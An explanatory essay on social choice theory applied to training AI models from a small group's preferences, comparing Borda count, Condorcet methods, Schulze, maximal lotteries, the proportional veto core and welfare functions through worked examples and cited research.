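Ruth and Omar rank the replies, from best to worst, X, Y, Z. Ingrid, Paul and Lena rank them Z, X, Y. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pattern of votes, with colors instead of replies. If each colleague compares each pair once, X wins 7 comparisons, Z wins 6 and Y wins 2.

With Z's score set at 0, the best fit gives X about 0.31 and Y about −1.24.

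| Pair | Actual vote | Vote the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 5 to 0 | 4.12 to 0.88 |
| X against Z | 2 to 3 | 2.88 to 2.12 |
| Z against Y | 3 to 2 | 3.88 to 1.12 |

Every prediction is inaccurate, but the totals are still 7, 6 and 2. The model gives X a 58% chance of being preferred to Z, although only 40% of the group prefer X.

One line of scores can't reproduce these votes. The unanimous vote for X over Y requires a wide gap between them. Z beat each of them by only 3 to 2, so it should sit slightly above both, which is impossible if they are far apart. The best fit puts Z between X and Y, which gives Z 0.88 too few votes against X and 0.88 too many against Y.

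A small lead in score can become a large difference in behavior. If training reached the exact optimum of the objective described earlier, the probability of each reply would change in proportion to exp(*r*/β), where β sets the drift penalty. If the assistant was initially equally likely to write X and Z, then with β at 0.1 it would end up roughly twenty times as likely to write X as Z. The three people who wanted an explanation would hardly ever get one, because the replies would not keep the 58–42 split.

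Developers sometimes settle each pair by majority vote before training and discard the margins. Halpern and colleagues point out that this amounts to a different voting rule. Here it would put Z first, so a step that looks like data cleaning can determine which notice the assistant learns to write.

### The case for choosing X

Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider it a defect that training can pass over a reply that most people rank first. But X is also a reasonable compromise, because everyone ranks it first or second, while two of the five people rank Z last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favoring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, which is appealing for people who must keep working together. The usual complaint is that it rewards bland replies over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

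Borda count can also rank replies in the same order as average satisfaction. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this happens when disagreement adds the same kind of random variation to people's opinions of every reply. That seems plausible when people differ in how carefully they read, but less so for the launch notice, where they are divided over one reply in particular.

Ruth and Omar both place Reply Y between X and Z, so Borda count treats X as two steps better than Z for each of them, or four in total. Ingrid, Paul and Lena put Z directly above X, which is one step each, or three in total, so X beats Z by one. If the extra steps mean that Ruth and Omar would really mind sending Z, X is probably the better choice. But they may find Y only slightly better than Z and Z perfectly acceptable, and their rankings would look the same.

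With only two options, nobody can rank one more than one place above the other, so Borda count always favors the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Pooled training teaches the assistant to mention the grant less, although the students who need it lose far more than the others gain. Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, for example by ranking their favorite's strongest rival last.

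### How one more draft changes the winner

X wins only because Y is included, even though Y is nobody's first choice. Without Y, the only comparison is between X and Z, and Z wins 3 to 2. Y is essentially X without the apology, and everyone ranks it directly below X, so adding it gives X five more wins and Z only three.

Z can benefit in the same way if the assistant also drafts a slightly clumsier version of it and all five colleagues rank that version just below the original.

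| Reply | Wins without the copy | Wins with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 6 | 11 |
| X | 7 | 9 |
| Copy of Z | – | 6 |
| Y | 2 | 4 |

Z now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about the original three replies. The new fit gives Z a 61% chance of beating X, close to the true 60%, but only because the two near-copies happen to offset each other.

The size of the effect depends on how people compare the copy with the original. If they had no preference and split evenly, each version of Z would win 8.5 comparisons and X would stay ahead with 9. It would take three such copies, rather than one, to put Z in the lead. The clumsy copy has a larger effect because all five people prefer the original to it, and a comparison records which reply someone preferred but not by how much.

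Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard reward training is sensitive to near-copies in general. To illustrate this, they had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original descriptions scored romance highest on average, but one trained on the data with near-copies added scored art highest.

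Their remedy weights each reply by how different it is from the others, so several versions of one answer share roughly the weight of a single reply. In the Paris test, this kept the average scores nearly the same with and without the copies. But the proof assumes people are almost indifferent between near-copies. If the weights of Z and its clumsy copy were halved, Z would still come out narrowly ahead of X, because everyone prefers Z to the copy. The team also says its test, which used simulated annotators and a single prompt, doesn't show how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

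I expect copies to be common in chats, since language models tend to write the same answer in slightly different words. Copies can also help an answer win by chance when there are few votes. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) studied websites that rank AI models by users' votes, and showed that a company can gain by entering the same model more than once. Each entry receives its own votes, so one may get lucky even if all voters have the same taste. Five people's votes on a few drafts are a very small sample, so luck could matter at least as much there.

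### Where a real chat departs from the theorem

In a real chat, the assistant's own drafting habits affect the result. When some replies appear more often than others, the relevant score is a reply's chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines Borda count this way, as wins divided by comparisons, so its value depends on how often each alternative appears. X stays ahead of Z only because it beats Y so easily. If the assistant drafts Y less than half as often as it drafts X or Z, the fit puts Z first. An update that makes the assistant less likely to write curt notices could therefore reverse the result even if the colleagues' preferences stay the same.

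That version of the theorem still requires the developer to draw both replies in each pair independently from the same pool. If the number of comparisons per pair varies in some other way, the right side of the equation for win totals is no longer the same function for every reply, and the fitted ranking may not match Borda count.

Some pairs may never be compared. Suppose the colleagues judge X against Z and Y against Z, but never X against Y. Both X and Y lose to Z by 3 to 2, so the model gives them the same score, about 0.41 below Z, even though all five colleagues prefer X to Y.

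A live channel usually supplies even less. If a developer has a model rewrite the notice to satisfy Paul, the result is one comparison, in which the rewrite beats X by 1 to 0. That comparison doesn't limit how far apart the scores should be. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't lead to Borda count either. With the yes-or-no training described earlier and a separate score for each reply, the best fit makes each reply's predicted chance of approval equal to the share of its ratings that were positive, so replies are ranked by their approval among the people who rated them.

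Few chats contain enough comparisons to run a Borda count on their own replies. As Procaccia et al. note, a new reply often appears in only one comparison. The reward model has to learn from similar replies in other conversations, so in practice it compares kinds of reply, such as short apologies and full explanations, across many groups. The five colleagues contribute only a few votes to that comparison, so the result that shapes their assistant mostly reflects other people's votes.

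### When the reward model cannot represent every ranking

Learning across conversations also breaks the theorem's other condition, that scores are unrestricted. A reward model has to score replies it has never seen, so it uses one set of parameters for all of them, and changing one score also changes others. With unrestricted scores, if everyone prefers one reply to another, the preferred reply gets the higher score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a restricted model can violate even this requirement, known as Pareto optimality.

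They studied models that represent each reply as a fixed list of features and score it with a weighted sum. This resembles a language model in which training adjusts only the last layer. Their counterexample needs just two features, which for a notice could be detail and warmth. Take a different group of five people. Three value detail and warmth equally, while the other two want less detail and don't care about warmth. They compare three notices:

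| Notice | Detail | Warmth | Ranking by three people | Ranking by two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | First | Third |
| B | 1 | 1 | Second | Second |
| C | 0 | 0 | Third | First |

The best-fitting weights are about 0.27 for detail and 0 for warmth. We then add a near-copy of each notice and refit the model. The copy of C has 0.01 less detail than C and 0.02 more warmth, the same proportions that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) used in a simulation of the problem. All five people prefer this copy to C. The three who value both features gain more warmth than they lose in detail, and the other two prefer less detail. But the refitted model still gives detail about ten times the weight of warmth, so it scores the copy below C.

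The many comparisons between very different notices largely determine the weights. The one comparison everyone agrees on involves such a small difference that it barely affects the fit. Ge and colleagues proved that the same failure can occur with a broad family of training objectives, including Bradley–Terry, even if everyone gives a complete ranking.

Ge and colleagues also tested a second requirement, pairwise majority consistency. If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model can represent it, training should produce that ranking. For the launch notice, that ranking is Z, X, Y. Borda count fails this test even with unrestricted scores, so the failure isn't specific to restricted models. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) had earlier found, in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, that models of this general type don't always follow the majority.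 Their examples relied on comparing some pairs more often than others, but Ge and colleagues showed that this can happen even when every pair is compared equally often.

Training on the majority's verdicts alone satisfies the second requirement, but Ge and colleagues proved that no rule using only those verdicts can guarantee the first for these models. They constructed another rule that meets both. It fills the ranking from the top, choosing from the replies the model can place in each position the one that beats the most others by majority vote, and it never reverses a unanimous preference. A developer using this rule must know the majority's choice on every pair of replies and which choices were unanimous, and a chat with one reply and three reactions doesn't provide either.

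Using a more flexible reward model doesn't guarantee a fix, as Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. With only three voters, they found violations of Pareto optimality for polynomial scoring functions of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and limits on the size of their parameters. The counterexamples become more elaborate as the model grows, and the one for polynomials of degree 10 uses 112 replies. They expect the result to extend to transformers, the networks behind current language models, but have not proved it.

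Hollender and Kraiczy also explain why disagreement causes the problem. When people disagree about a pair of replies, training penalizes a wide gap between their scores, because the gap makes some of the recorded choices very improbable. Disagreement therefore limits how large the model's weights can grow, much as a fixed limit on their overall size would. Comparisons that are common, or that involve large differences between replies, have the most influence on how the model divides that limited size among its weights.

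This suggests changing the data instead of the model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality returns for weighted-sum models if the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly, all the differences have the same size, and at least two voters have different priorities. Covering the directions evenly is not enough when the sizes vary. Majority consistency can still fail under the ideal conditions, though they question whether it is desirable, because it can let a tiny change in the vote flip the whole result. A developer can rescale the differences fairly easily, but it is harder to cover the directions evenly in a chat, where the assistant's habits determine which replies people see.

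These proofs show that failures can occur but not how often, and they don't cover a large reward model that adjusts all its layers during training. Still, unanimity matters more in a small group than in a large pool of annotators, because hundreds of strangers will rarely all agree about two replies, while five colleagues often will, as they do about X and Y. A developer could look for pairs on which everyone agrees and check that the reward model ranks them as the group did. This requires knowing who gave each judgement, because in pooled feedback a vote of 5 to 0 could be one person voting five times.

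## Voting rules that combine rankings

A developer who knows which participant gave each judgment can choose a voting rule instead of getting Borda count by default. Voting theorists compare rules by their properties, a few of which matter especially to a group that shares an assistant.

One criterion for voting rules is respect for unanimity, also called Pareto optimality. Another is Condorcet consistency, which means the rule picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. A Condorcet winner is a reply that beats every other reply in a head-to-head majority vote. For the launch notice, the Condorcet winner is Reply Z, the full explanation, which beats both X and Y by 3 to 2.

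Independence of clones means that adding a near-copy of one reply can't change whether some other reply wins. Two replies are clones if nobody ranks a third reply between them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a group choosing where to eat, in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins on first choices with 48%.

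Anonymity means that swapping two people's ballots doesn't change the result, so everyone's vote counts equally. Conitzer and colleagues doubt that AI training always needs anonymity, because some evaluators know more than others.

Borda count respects unanimity and anonymity but lacks the other two properties. Comparing replies by majority vote avoids the problems Borda count had with the launch notice. Z wins whether or not the assistant also drafts Y, and it still wins if the assistant adds a clumsy copy of Z.

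There may be no Condorcet winner. Suppose three people rank replies A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. If all rankings were equally likely, five people ranking three replies would produce a cycle like this about 7% of the time.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the standard modern version. It concerns a finite group of people and a fixed set of at least three options. Each person ranks the options, possibly with ties, and a rule turns these rankings into a result for the group. No rule meets all five of these conditions:

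| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows |
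| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | How the group ranks two options depends only on how each person ranks those two |

Majority comparison fails the second condition because it can produce a cycle. Borda count fails the last condition, independence. If Ruth and Omar started ranking Y below Z, Borda count would switch from X to Z, even though nobody had changed how they ranked X against Z. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a group that wants to avoid dictators and vetoes has to relax independence.

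A group that needs only one reply doesn't have to rank the rest, but Conitzer and colleagues mention a similar theorem for rules that pick only a winner. The three-person cycle shows the reason. Suppose a rule follows the majority when there are two replies, and picks A when there are three. If the assistant had never drafted B, C would have won, because two of the three people prefer C to A. The same thing happens if the rule picks B or C, so any such rule must sometimes let a losing draft affect the result.

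Under the theorem, a rule can still choose the Condorcet winner when there is one, and can still treat everyone equally. The theorem also assumes that people might hold any combination of preferences, which is often too pessimistic. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities can't form a cycle if an odd number of people judge options along a single scale and each likes an option less the further it lies from their ideal. The launch notices fit this pattern. In order of detail, they are Y, X and Z. Two people's ideal is X, and three people's is Z. Under Black's conditions the middle person's ideal always wins, which here is Z.

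Arrow's framework also uses only the order of people's preferences. Knowing how strongly people feel would allow other rules, but those rules would need a way to compare one person's feelings with another's.

### The Schulze method

Markus Schulze proposed his method in 1997 to choose a winner when majority preferences form a cycle. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) reports that more than 200 organizations use it, including the Debian software project. The Habermas Machine also uses it.

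Take nine voters. Four rank the replies A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. The first step is to count the votes for each pair:

- A beats B by 6 to 3.
- B beats C by 7 to 2.
- C beats A by 5 to 4.

The majorities form a cycle, so the next step is to look for indirect support. A path is a chain of comparisons from one reply to another, and its strength is the smallest number of votes behind any comparison in the chain. A loses to C directly, but A beats B with 6 votes and B beats C with 7, so the path from A to C through B has a strength of 6. For every pair of replies, the method finds the strongest path in each direction and ranks the reply with the stronger path to the other higher.

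| Pair | Strongest path for the first reply | Strongest path for the second reply |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A to B: 6 | B to C to A: 5 |
| A and C | A to B to C: 6 | C to A: 5 |
| B and C | B to C: 7 | C to A to B: 5 |

A wins, followed by B and then C. With three replies in a cycle, this amounts to ignoring the narrowest majority, which here is the 5 to 4 vote for C over A. Those five voters would still prefer C to the winner, but if B or C won, an even larger majority would prefer another reply. Borda count gives A and B ten wins each and can't choose between them.

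Schulze proves that the method respects unanimity, chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one, and is independent of clones. It is also monotonic, which means a winning reply can't lose because someone moves it up their ranking. *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) describes it as one of very few methods that are both monotonic and independent of clones, and names only one other well-established example, Ranked Pairs.

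### Maximal lotteries

A rule can also respond to a cycle by choosing at random, with carefully chosen probabilities. Let *M* be a table of margins, where the entry for A against B is the number of people who prefer A minus the number who prefer B. A lottery *p* gives each reply a probability. It is maximal if, for every other lottery *q*,

$$p^{T} M q \geq 0$$

If one reply is drawn from *p* and another from *q*, on average at least as many people prefer the reply from *p* as prefer the one from *q*.

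For the nine voters, the margins are 3 for A over B, 5 for B over C and 1 for C over A. The maximal lottery gives A a probability of 5/9, B 1/9 and C 3/9. A rival who always chose A would only break even against this lottery, because A would beat B by 3 one time in nine and lose to C by 1 three times in nine. A rival who always chose B or always chose C would also break even. C gets more probability than B, even though B beats C by 5, because C is the only reply that beats A.

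When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it. Z would therefore win 100% of the time, even though Ruth and Omar, two of the five voters, prefer another option. The method randomizes when majorities conflict, but it doesn't give options a chance of winning in proportion to their support.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues emphasize a 2020 result by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt, who found that maximal lotteries are the only way to satisfy versions of independence, unanimity and anonymity together. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because the result concerns preferences between lotteries and restricts the form those preferences can take.

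Language models already generate text partly at random, so a lottery over replies suits them. A lottery works less well for a one-off decision, such as the wording of a single launch notice, because the group gets only one draw and fair odds do little for members who dislike the result.

### Training by self-play

Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that a form of training called Nash learning from human feedback leads to a maximal lottery. It treats training as a contest between two versions of the assistant, π and π′:

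$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \sum_{a,b} \pi(a)\, P(a \succ b)\, \pi'(b)$$

Here *P*(*a* ≻ *b*) is the share of people who prefer *a* to *b*, with anyone who is indifferent counting as half a vote for each. The assistant looks for a mixture of replies that no other mixture can beat. This mixture is the maximal lottery, because vote shares and margins contain the same information. The method also works with ordinary comparison data, as long as indifferent people choose at random rather than, for instance, favoring the reply they see first.

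In practice, the assistant can play against itself by drafting several replies to the same prompt. Each reply's reward is its average share of the vote against the others, so the same reply can earn different rewards depending on what else the assistant is currently writing.

In the launch notice example, if the assistant is equally likely to draft X, Y and Z, their average vote shares are 63% for X, 57% for Z and 30% for Y, counting a draft against its own copy as 50%. Training at first favors X, as Borda count does. But training also makes Y rarer, which shrinks X's lead over Z, because X leads only by doing better against Y. If *p* is the share of drafts that are Y, X's lead over Z is 0.5*p* − 0.1. Once Y makes up less than a fifth of the drafts, Z has a higher average share than X, and training starts to favor Z.

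Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2, a small Google model with 2 billion parameters, by training it to name a favorite color. For each experiment they generated 2,048 comparisons from simulated voters. They trained one copy with a reward model and another by self-play.

| Simulated voters | Trained with a reward model | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
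| The same voters, without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three voters whose rankings form a cycle | One color every time, green in this run | Each color about a third of the time |

The results match the theory, but the task was very easy. It had only three possible answers, and the self-play method could look up the exact vote share for each pair. A real assistant would need a model to predict how a group would vote on any two replies, and errors in those predictions would affect the outcome. The team also filled a tenth of each training batch with equal numbers of the three colors, so that none disappeared too early. That would be difficult if the possible replies weren't listed in advance.

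### The case for social choice in AI training

Social choice is the field that studies rules like these. In a position paper, Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should draw on the field instead of improvising. They expect deliberate aggregation to be fairer, catch more factual mistakes and be more widely accepted.

In one example with 23 voters and three options, Borda count, instant runoff and Ranked Pairs each produce a different winner. Someone has to decide which rule to use, even if only by leaving the default in place.

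Their simplest proposal adds one step to preference training. A small jury ranks several replies to a prompt, a voting rule combines the rankings, and the reward model trains on the result. For the launch notice, a Condorcet-consistent rule would supply the comparisons Z over X, Z over Y and X over Y.

This would settle disagreement within each jury but not between juries. If several juries judged the same replies, the reward model would pool their verdicts, and could again do so by Borda count. A jury that split 3 to 2 would have as much influence as one that agreed 5 to 0, unless the developer kept the vote margins.

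Another of their proposals avoids training. The assistant drafts many replies, a model predicts how each person would rate them, and a voting rule picks the one to send. This fits a shared conversation better because it counts the preferences of the people who receive the reply.

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to preference training and argues that no single voting rule can align an assistant with everyone while respecting democratic norms. He also cites the economist Amartya Sen's theorem that following unanimous preferences can conflict with giving each of two people the final say over a private matter of their own. Mishra recommends building assistants for particular groups of users and wants developers to disclose their voting rules.

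The disclosure proposal is sensible whatever one thinks of the theorem, but the pessimism goes further than Arrow's result supports. Borda count and the Schulze method give up independence of irrelevant alternatives, but both treat everyone equally. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, similarly warn against reading the theorem as proof that direct public input is unworkable. They argue that the properties that matter depend on the decision.

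### Replies are not candidates on a ballot

Dai and Fleisig have a different objection to borrowing voting theory. Voters can rank a whole list of candidates, but an assistant could write an unlimited number of replies, and different evaluators see different ones. Preference training also has to produce scores for replies no evaluator has seen, while an election only has to produce a winner.

They therefore rewrite some of the properties for reward models. Their version of unanimity requires that if everyone in the population prefers one reply to another by more than some margin, the replies' scores also differ by more than that margin, even for unseen replies. Their version of Condorcet consistency makes a bigger change. It uses the average strength of people's preferences instead of the number of people who prefer each reply, so a minority with strong enough preferences could outweigh a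 majority.

An and Du add that the model changes as developers collect data, so the set of replies changes too. They regard results like Arrow's as useful but not decisive warnings in this setting.

The objection applies more strongly to training than to choosing the next reply. If the assistant shows five colleagues three drafts and asks which to send, the colleagues are voting much as they would in an ordinary election.

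Maura-Rivero and colleagues accept that a single reply will rarely beat every other possible reply. They suggest aiming for the Smith set, the smallest group of replies in which every member beats every reply outside it. This set always exists, but with so many possible replies it could be very large, and nobody could check its members against everything else the assistant might have written.

### Finding common ground among unlimited statements

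*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) measures a set of replies by how likely the model is to draft one of them, so the number of possible replies doesn't matter. The paper also rejects majority rule as a test of common ground, because a slim majority can override everyone else.

Their alternative is the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in the early 1980s. It gives every group of voters a veto that grows with the group's size. A group *T*, out of *n* voters, can block a reply if all its members prefer every reply in some set *S* to it and

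$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \varepsilon$$

where μ(*S*) is the probability that the model drafts a reply in *S*, and ε is a tolerance that makes blocking harder. A group with 30% of the voters can thus block a reply, at zero tolerance, if it prefers more than 70% of what the model would write. The core contains the replies that no group can block.

Suppose the assistant is equally likely to draft each launch notice and the tolerance is zero. Ruth and Omar are 40% of the group, so they can block a draft if they both prefer more than 60% of the drafts to it. They can block Z because they prefer X and Y, which are 67% of the drafts. The other three would need to prefer more than 40% of the drafts to X to block it, but they prefer only Z, which is 33%. The whole group can block Y because everyone prefers X to it. This leaves X, which is also the Borda winner, and rules out Z, the Condorcet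 winner.

This result depends on which drafts the assistant writes. If it had never written Y, or had also written the clumsy copy of Z, only Z would remain. Chooi and colleagues deliberately accept this kind of dependence. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral summaries and one summary that insults a minority. If voters don't distinguish among the neutral summaries, a clone-proof rule treats all 99 as one option, so the insulting summary wins with a slight majority. Under their rule, even a small minority can block it. They also consider clone-proofness fragile, because it protects only against copies that every voter ranks next to each other.

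To find a reply in the core, the model first drafts many replies. A randomly chosen voter removes the one they like least, then another random voter does the same, until one reply is left. The number of drafts needed grows roughly with 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance, and doesn't depend on how many voters or possible replies there are. Chooi and colleagues, who proposed this method, proved that no other can do substantially better in the worst case.

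Their formula requires nearly 10,800 drafts for a tolerance of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success. Just 30 drafts would have a 95% chance of including an acceptable reply, but identifying that reply with confidence is much harder than writing it.

In tests, far fewer drafts were enough. For each of six political topics, GPT-5 mini played 100 people with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each and ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. Each voting rule saw only 20 voters and 20 statements. Chooi and colleagues then calculated the smallest tolerance at which the chosen statement would be in the core for all 100 voters, so lower figures are better. These are the averages for abortion, one of the most divisive topics:

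| How the statement was chosen | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | – |
| Schulze method | 0.0108 | – |
| Most first choices | 0.0865 | – |
| Written by a model told only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Written by a model given the voters' backgrounds | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

The veto rule's lead is expected because the rule is a version of Moulin's procedure, which is designed to find statements in the core. The Schulze method fell short by only about one percentage point, which suggests that it seldom overrode a sizable minority in these tests, though it offers no guarantee. Choosing the statement ranked first most often did worse than choosing at random. The rules finished in the same order on real election data.

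With the conservative voters, compromises written by a model that knew only the topic did worse than random statements, presumably because they were suited to a broader public. An assistant that guesses what a particular team would accept could make the same mistake.

This approach handles the unlimited number of replies, but its result can change when the model does. For the launch notice, X is the only reply in the core as long as fewer than 40% of drafts are Z, and above 40% the only one is Z. Training that made full explanations slightly more common could therefore give their supporters the power to block X. A developer could prevent this by measuring μ on a fixed earlier version of the model. Chooi and colleagues suggest that a model without preference training might be neutral enough, but the choice of model still affects which participants can block which replies.

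### What changes in a small group

Ties are much more common among a few people than in a large electorate. If four people are each equally likely to prefer either of two replies, they split evenly 37.5% of the time. A hundred people split evenly 8% of the time. One more person would decide the result whenever the others tie, so these are also the chances that a fifth or 101st person would decide it.

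If Lena doesn't vote on the launch notice, X and Z tie at 2 to 2. Z also ties with Y, while X beats Y by 4 to 0. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) includes a proof that any option which ties or beats every rival is among the Schulze winners, so X and Z share first place. Maximal lotteries also leave the choice open, because every split of probability between X and Z is maximal. Borda count picks X. The group's verdict then depends on a tie-breaking rule and on whether Lena votes.

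The veto rule can make one person decisive even when nobody is absent. With five participants and 21 equally likely drafts, each person can rule out the four they like least. A veto protects someone who would find a reply humiliating, but it also lets one participant block a reply that the other four love.

Missing comparisons are another problem. Schulze's suggested ballot treats unranked options as worse than all ranked ones. That is reasonable in an election, where voters can see the full list, but in a chat it would count Ruth's heart on X as a preference for X over drafts she had never seen.

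When rankings have gaps, it also matters how a rule measures the strength of a majority. Schulze shows that the common measures agree when everyone ranks everything without ties, but can disagree otherwise. Suppose all five participants compare A with B, and A wins 3 to 2. Only the two who prefer B compare it with C, and both choose B. Only the three who prefer A compare it with C, and all choose C. The Schulze method picks B if it measures majorities by margin, because A's majority over B is then the weakest. If it measures them by number of supporters, B's majority over C is the weakest, so it picks C.

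C is the better answer here. The three people who prefer C to A and A to B presumably also prefer C to B, which would make C the Condorcet winner. A developer can fill in implied preferences like these before counting if the records show who made each comparison.

Asking people for all of their preferences is rarely practical. If the assistant started with 20 drafts and found each person's least favorite by showing them two at a time, the veto procedure would take 190 comparisons, an average of 38 for each of the five colleagues.

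## Counting how strongly people feel, and protecting the worst-off

Rankings can't show whether Ruth finds the full explanation in Reply Z a little long or thinks it will lose the company a customer, but scores can. Suppose three other colleagues, Nadia, Tom and Yusuf, score three replies out of 10:

| Reply | Nadia | Tom | Yusuf | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 81 | 1 |
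| B | 8 | 6 | 4 | 18 | 192 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |

Adding the scores picks A, multiplying them picks B, and going by the lowest score picks C. Borda count, the Schulze method and maximal lotteries would all pick A, because two of the three people rank it first. They would pick A whether Yusuf gave it a 1 or a 3.9.

### From the sum to the minimum

A social welfare function is a formula that turns each person's level of satisfaction into one figure for the group. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used a family of them, called isoelastic, to choose between draft consensus statements:

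$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \cdots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s score and α is the group's aversion to inequality. At α = 0 the formula gives the average, which ranks replies in the same order as the sum. At α = 1 the exponent is undefined, so the *n*th root of the product of the scores replaces the formula. As α grows without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. This limit is often called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging a society by how its worst-off members fare.

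At α = 0.5, the formula averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result. Square roots grow more slowly as scores rise, so an extra point raises the result more when it goes to someone with a low score. Reply A gets 5.4 and Reply B gets 5.9. For these three people, A ranks first until α reaches about 0.24, B ranks first from there to about 4.8, and C ranks first beyond that.

For any α above 0, moving a point from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises the total, as long as the gap between them is more than a point. Economists call this the Pigou–Dalton principle, and *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) uses it to decide which functions of this type are acceptable. Such transfers don't change the plain sum.

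### The case for counting strengths

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. If scores are positive and comparable between people, ranking options by either the sum or the product of their scores respects unanimity, treats everyone equally and never produces a cycle, and the order of A and B depends only on how people score those two. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) calls this kind of richer information the most promising escape from the theorem. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) is less favorable, because the workable rules still have to ignore some facts about how satisfaction is distributed.

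In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi argued for the sum in particular. As *The Sign Estimator* (2025) sets it out, suppose each person's choices between gambles follow the standard axioms of expected utility, and so do the group's. Suppose also that the group treats people symmetrically, and is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Then the group must be maximizing the sum of its members' utilities. The easiest condition to reject is that the group's choices follow the axioms. A group violates them if it would rather toss a coin between Nadia's favorite and Yusuf's than give one of them their way, even when both outcomes are equally good overall.

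The strength of people's preferences also matters when training improves some replies at the expense of others. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give an example in which one model fixes a dangerous medical error, worth 100, and another polishes the style of two answers, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only comparisons can always find the best available model.

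Whitfill and Slocum's remedy was to ask labelers how much they would pay for the better reply. Five labelers did this for over 25,000 pairs, and reported that it took roughly 6–10% longer than only picking the better reply. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the choices alone. That shows the amounts weren't just noise, although the model trained on amounts had the advantage of learning from the same kind of answer it was predicting. The labelers never actually paid, and Whitfill and Slocum treat the task as serving only the developer's preference. They don't claim to have solved the problem of combining several people's preferences.

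### Does one person's 8 mean the same as another's?

All of this depends on people's scores being comparable. Bakker and colleagues assume that they are, "for simplicity". But Yusuf may just be a harsh grader, or may use a narrower part of the scale than Nadia does. Correcting for either habit can change the winner:

| Treatment of the scores | Sum picks | Product picks | Minimum picks |
|---|---|---|---|
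| As given | A | B | C |
| Add 3 to each of Yusuf's scores | A | B | B |
| Double each of Yusuf's scores | B | B | B |
| Stretch each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 | A | B | B |

Each rule requires people's scores to be comparable in a different way. The sum rule requires a one-point difference to mean the same to everyone, but it works even if Yusuf marks everything three points low. The minimum rule requires Yusuf's 5 to describe the same level of satisfaction as Nadia's 5. The product rule works even if people use units of different sizes, since doubling Yusuf's scores doubles every product, but everyone has to mean the same thing by zero.

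A developer could try to remove such habits by rescaling the ratings. The simplest method gives each person's least-liked reply a 0 and their favorite a 1. Another subtracts each rater's average and divides by their standard deviation. *DARC* (2026) does this for reward models that score on different scales. Whitfill and Slocum likewise divide each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation.

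Rescaling assumes that everyone has about the same amount at stake. If a colleague scored the replies 7, 7 and 6, the first method would turn these scores into 1, 1 and 0, so a mild preference would count as much as Yusuf's. The rescaled scores would also no longer show that this colleague was fairly happy with all three replies, and the minimum rule depends on that information.

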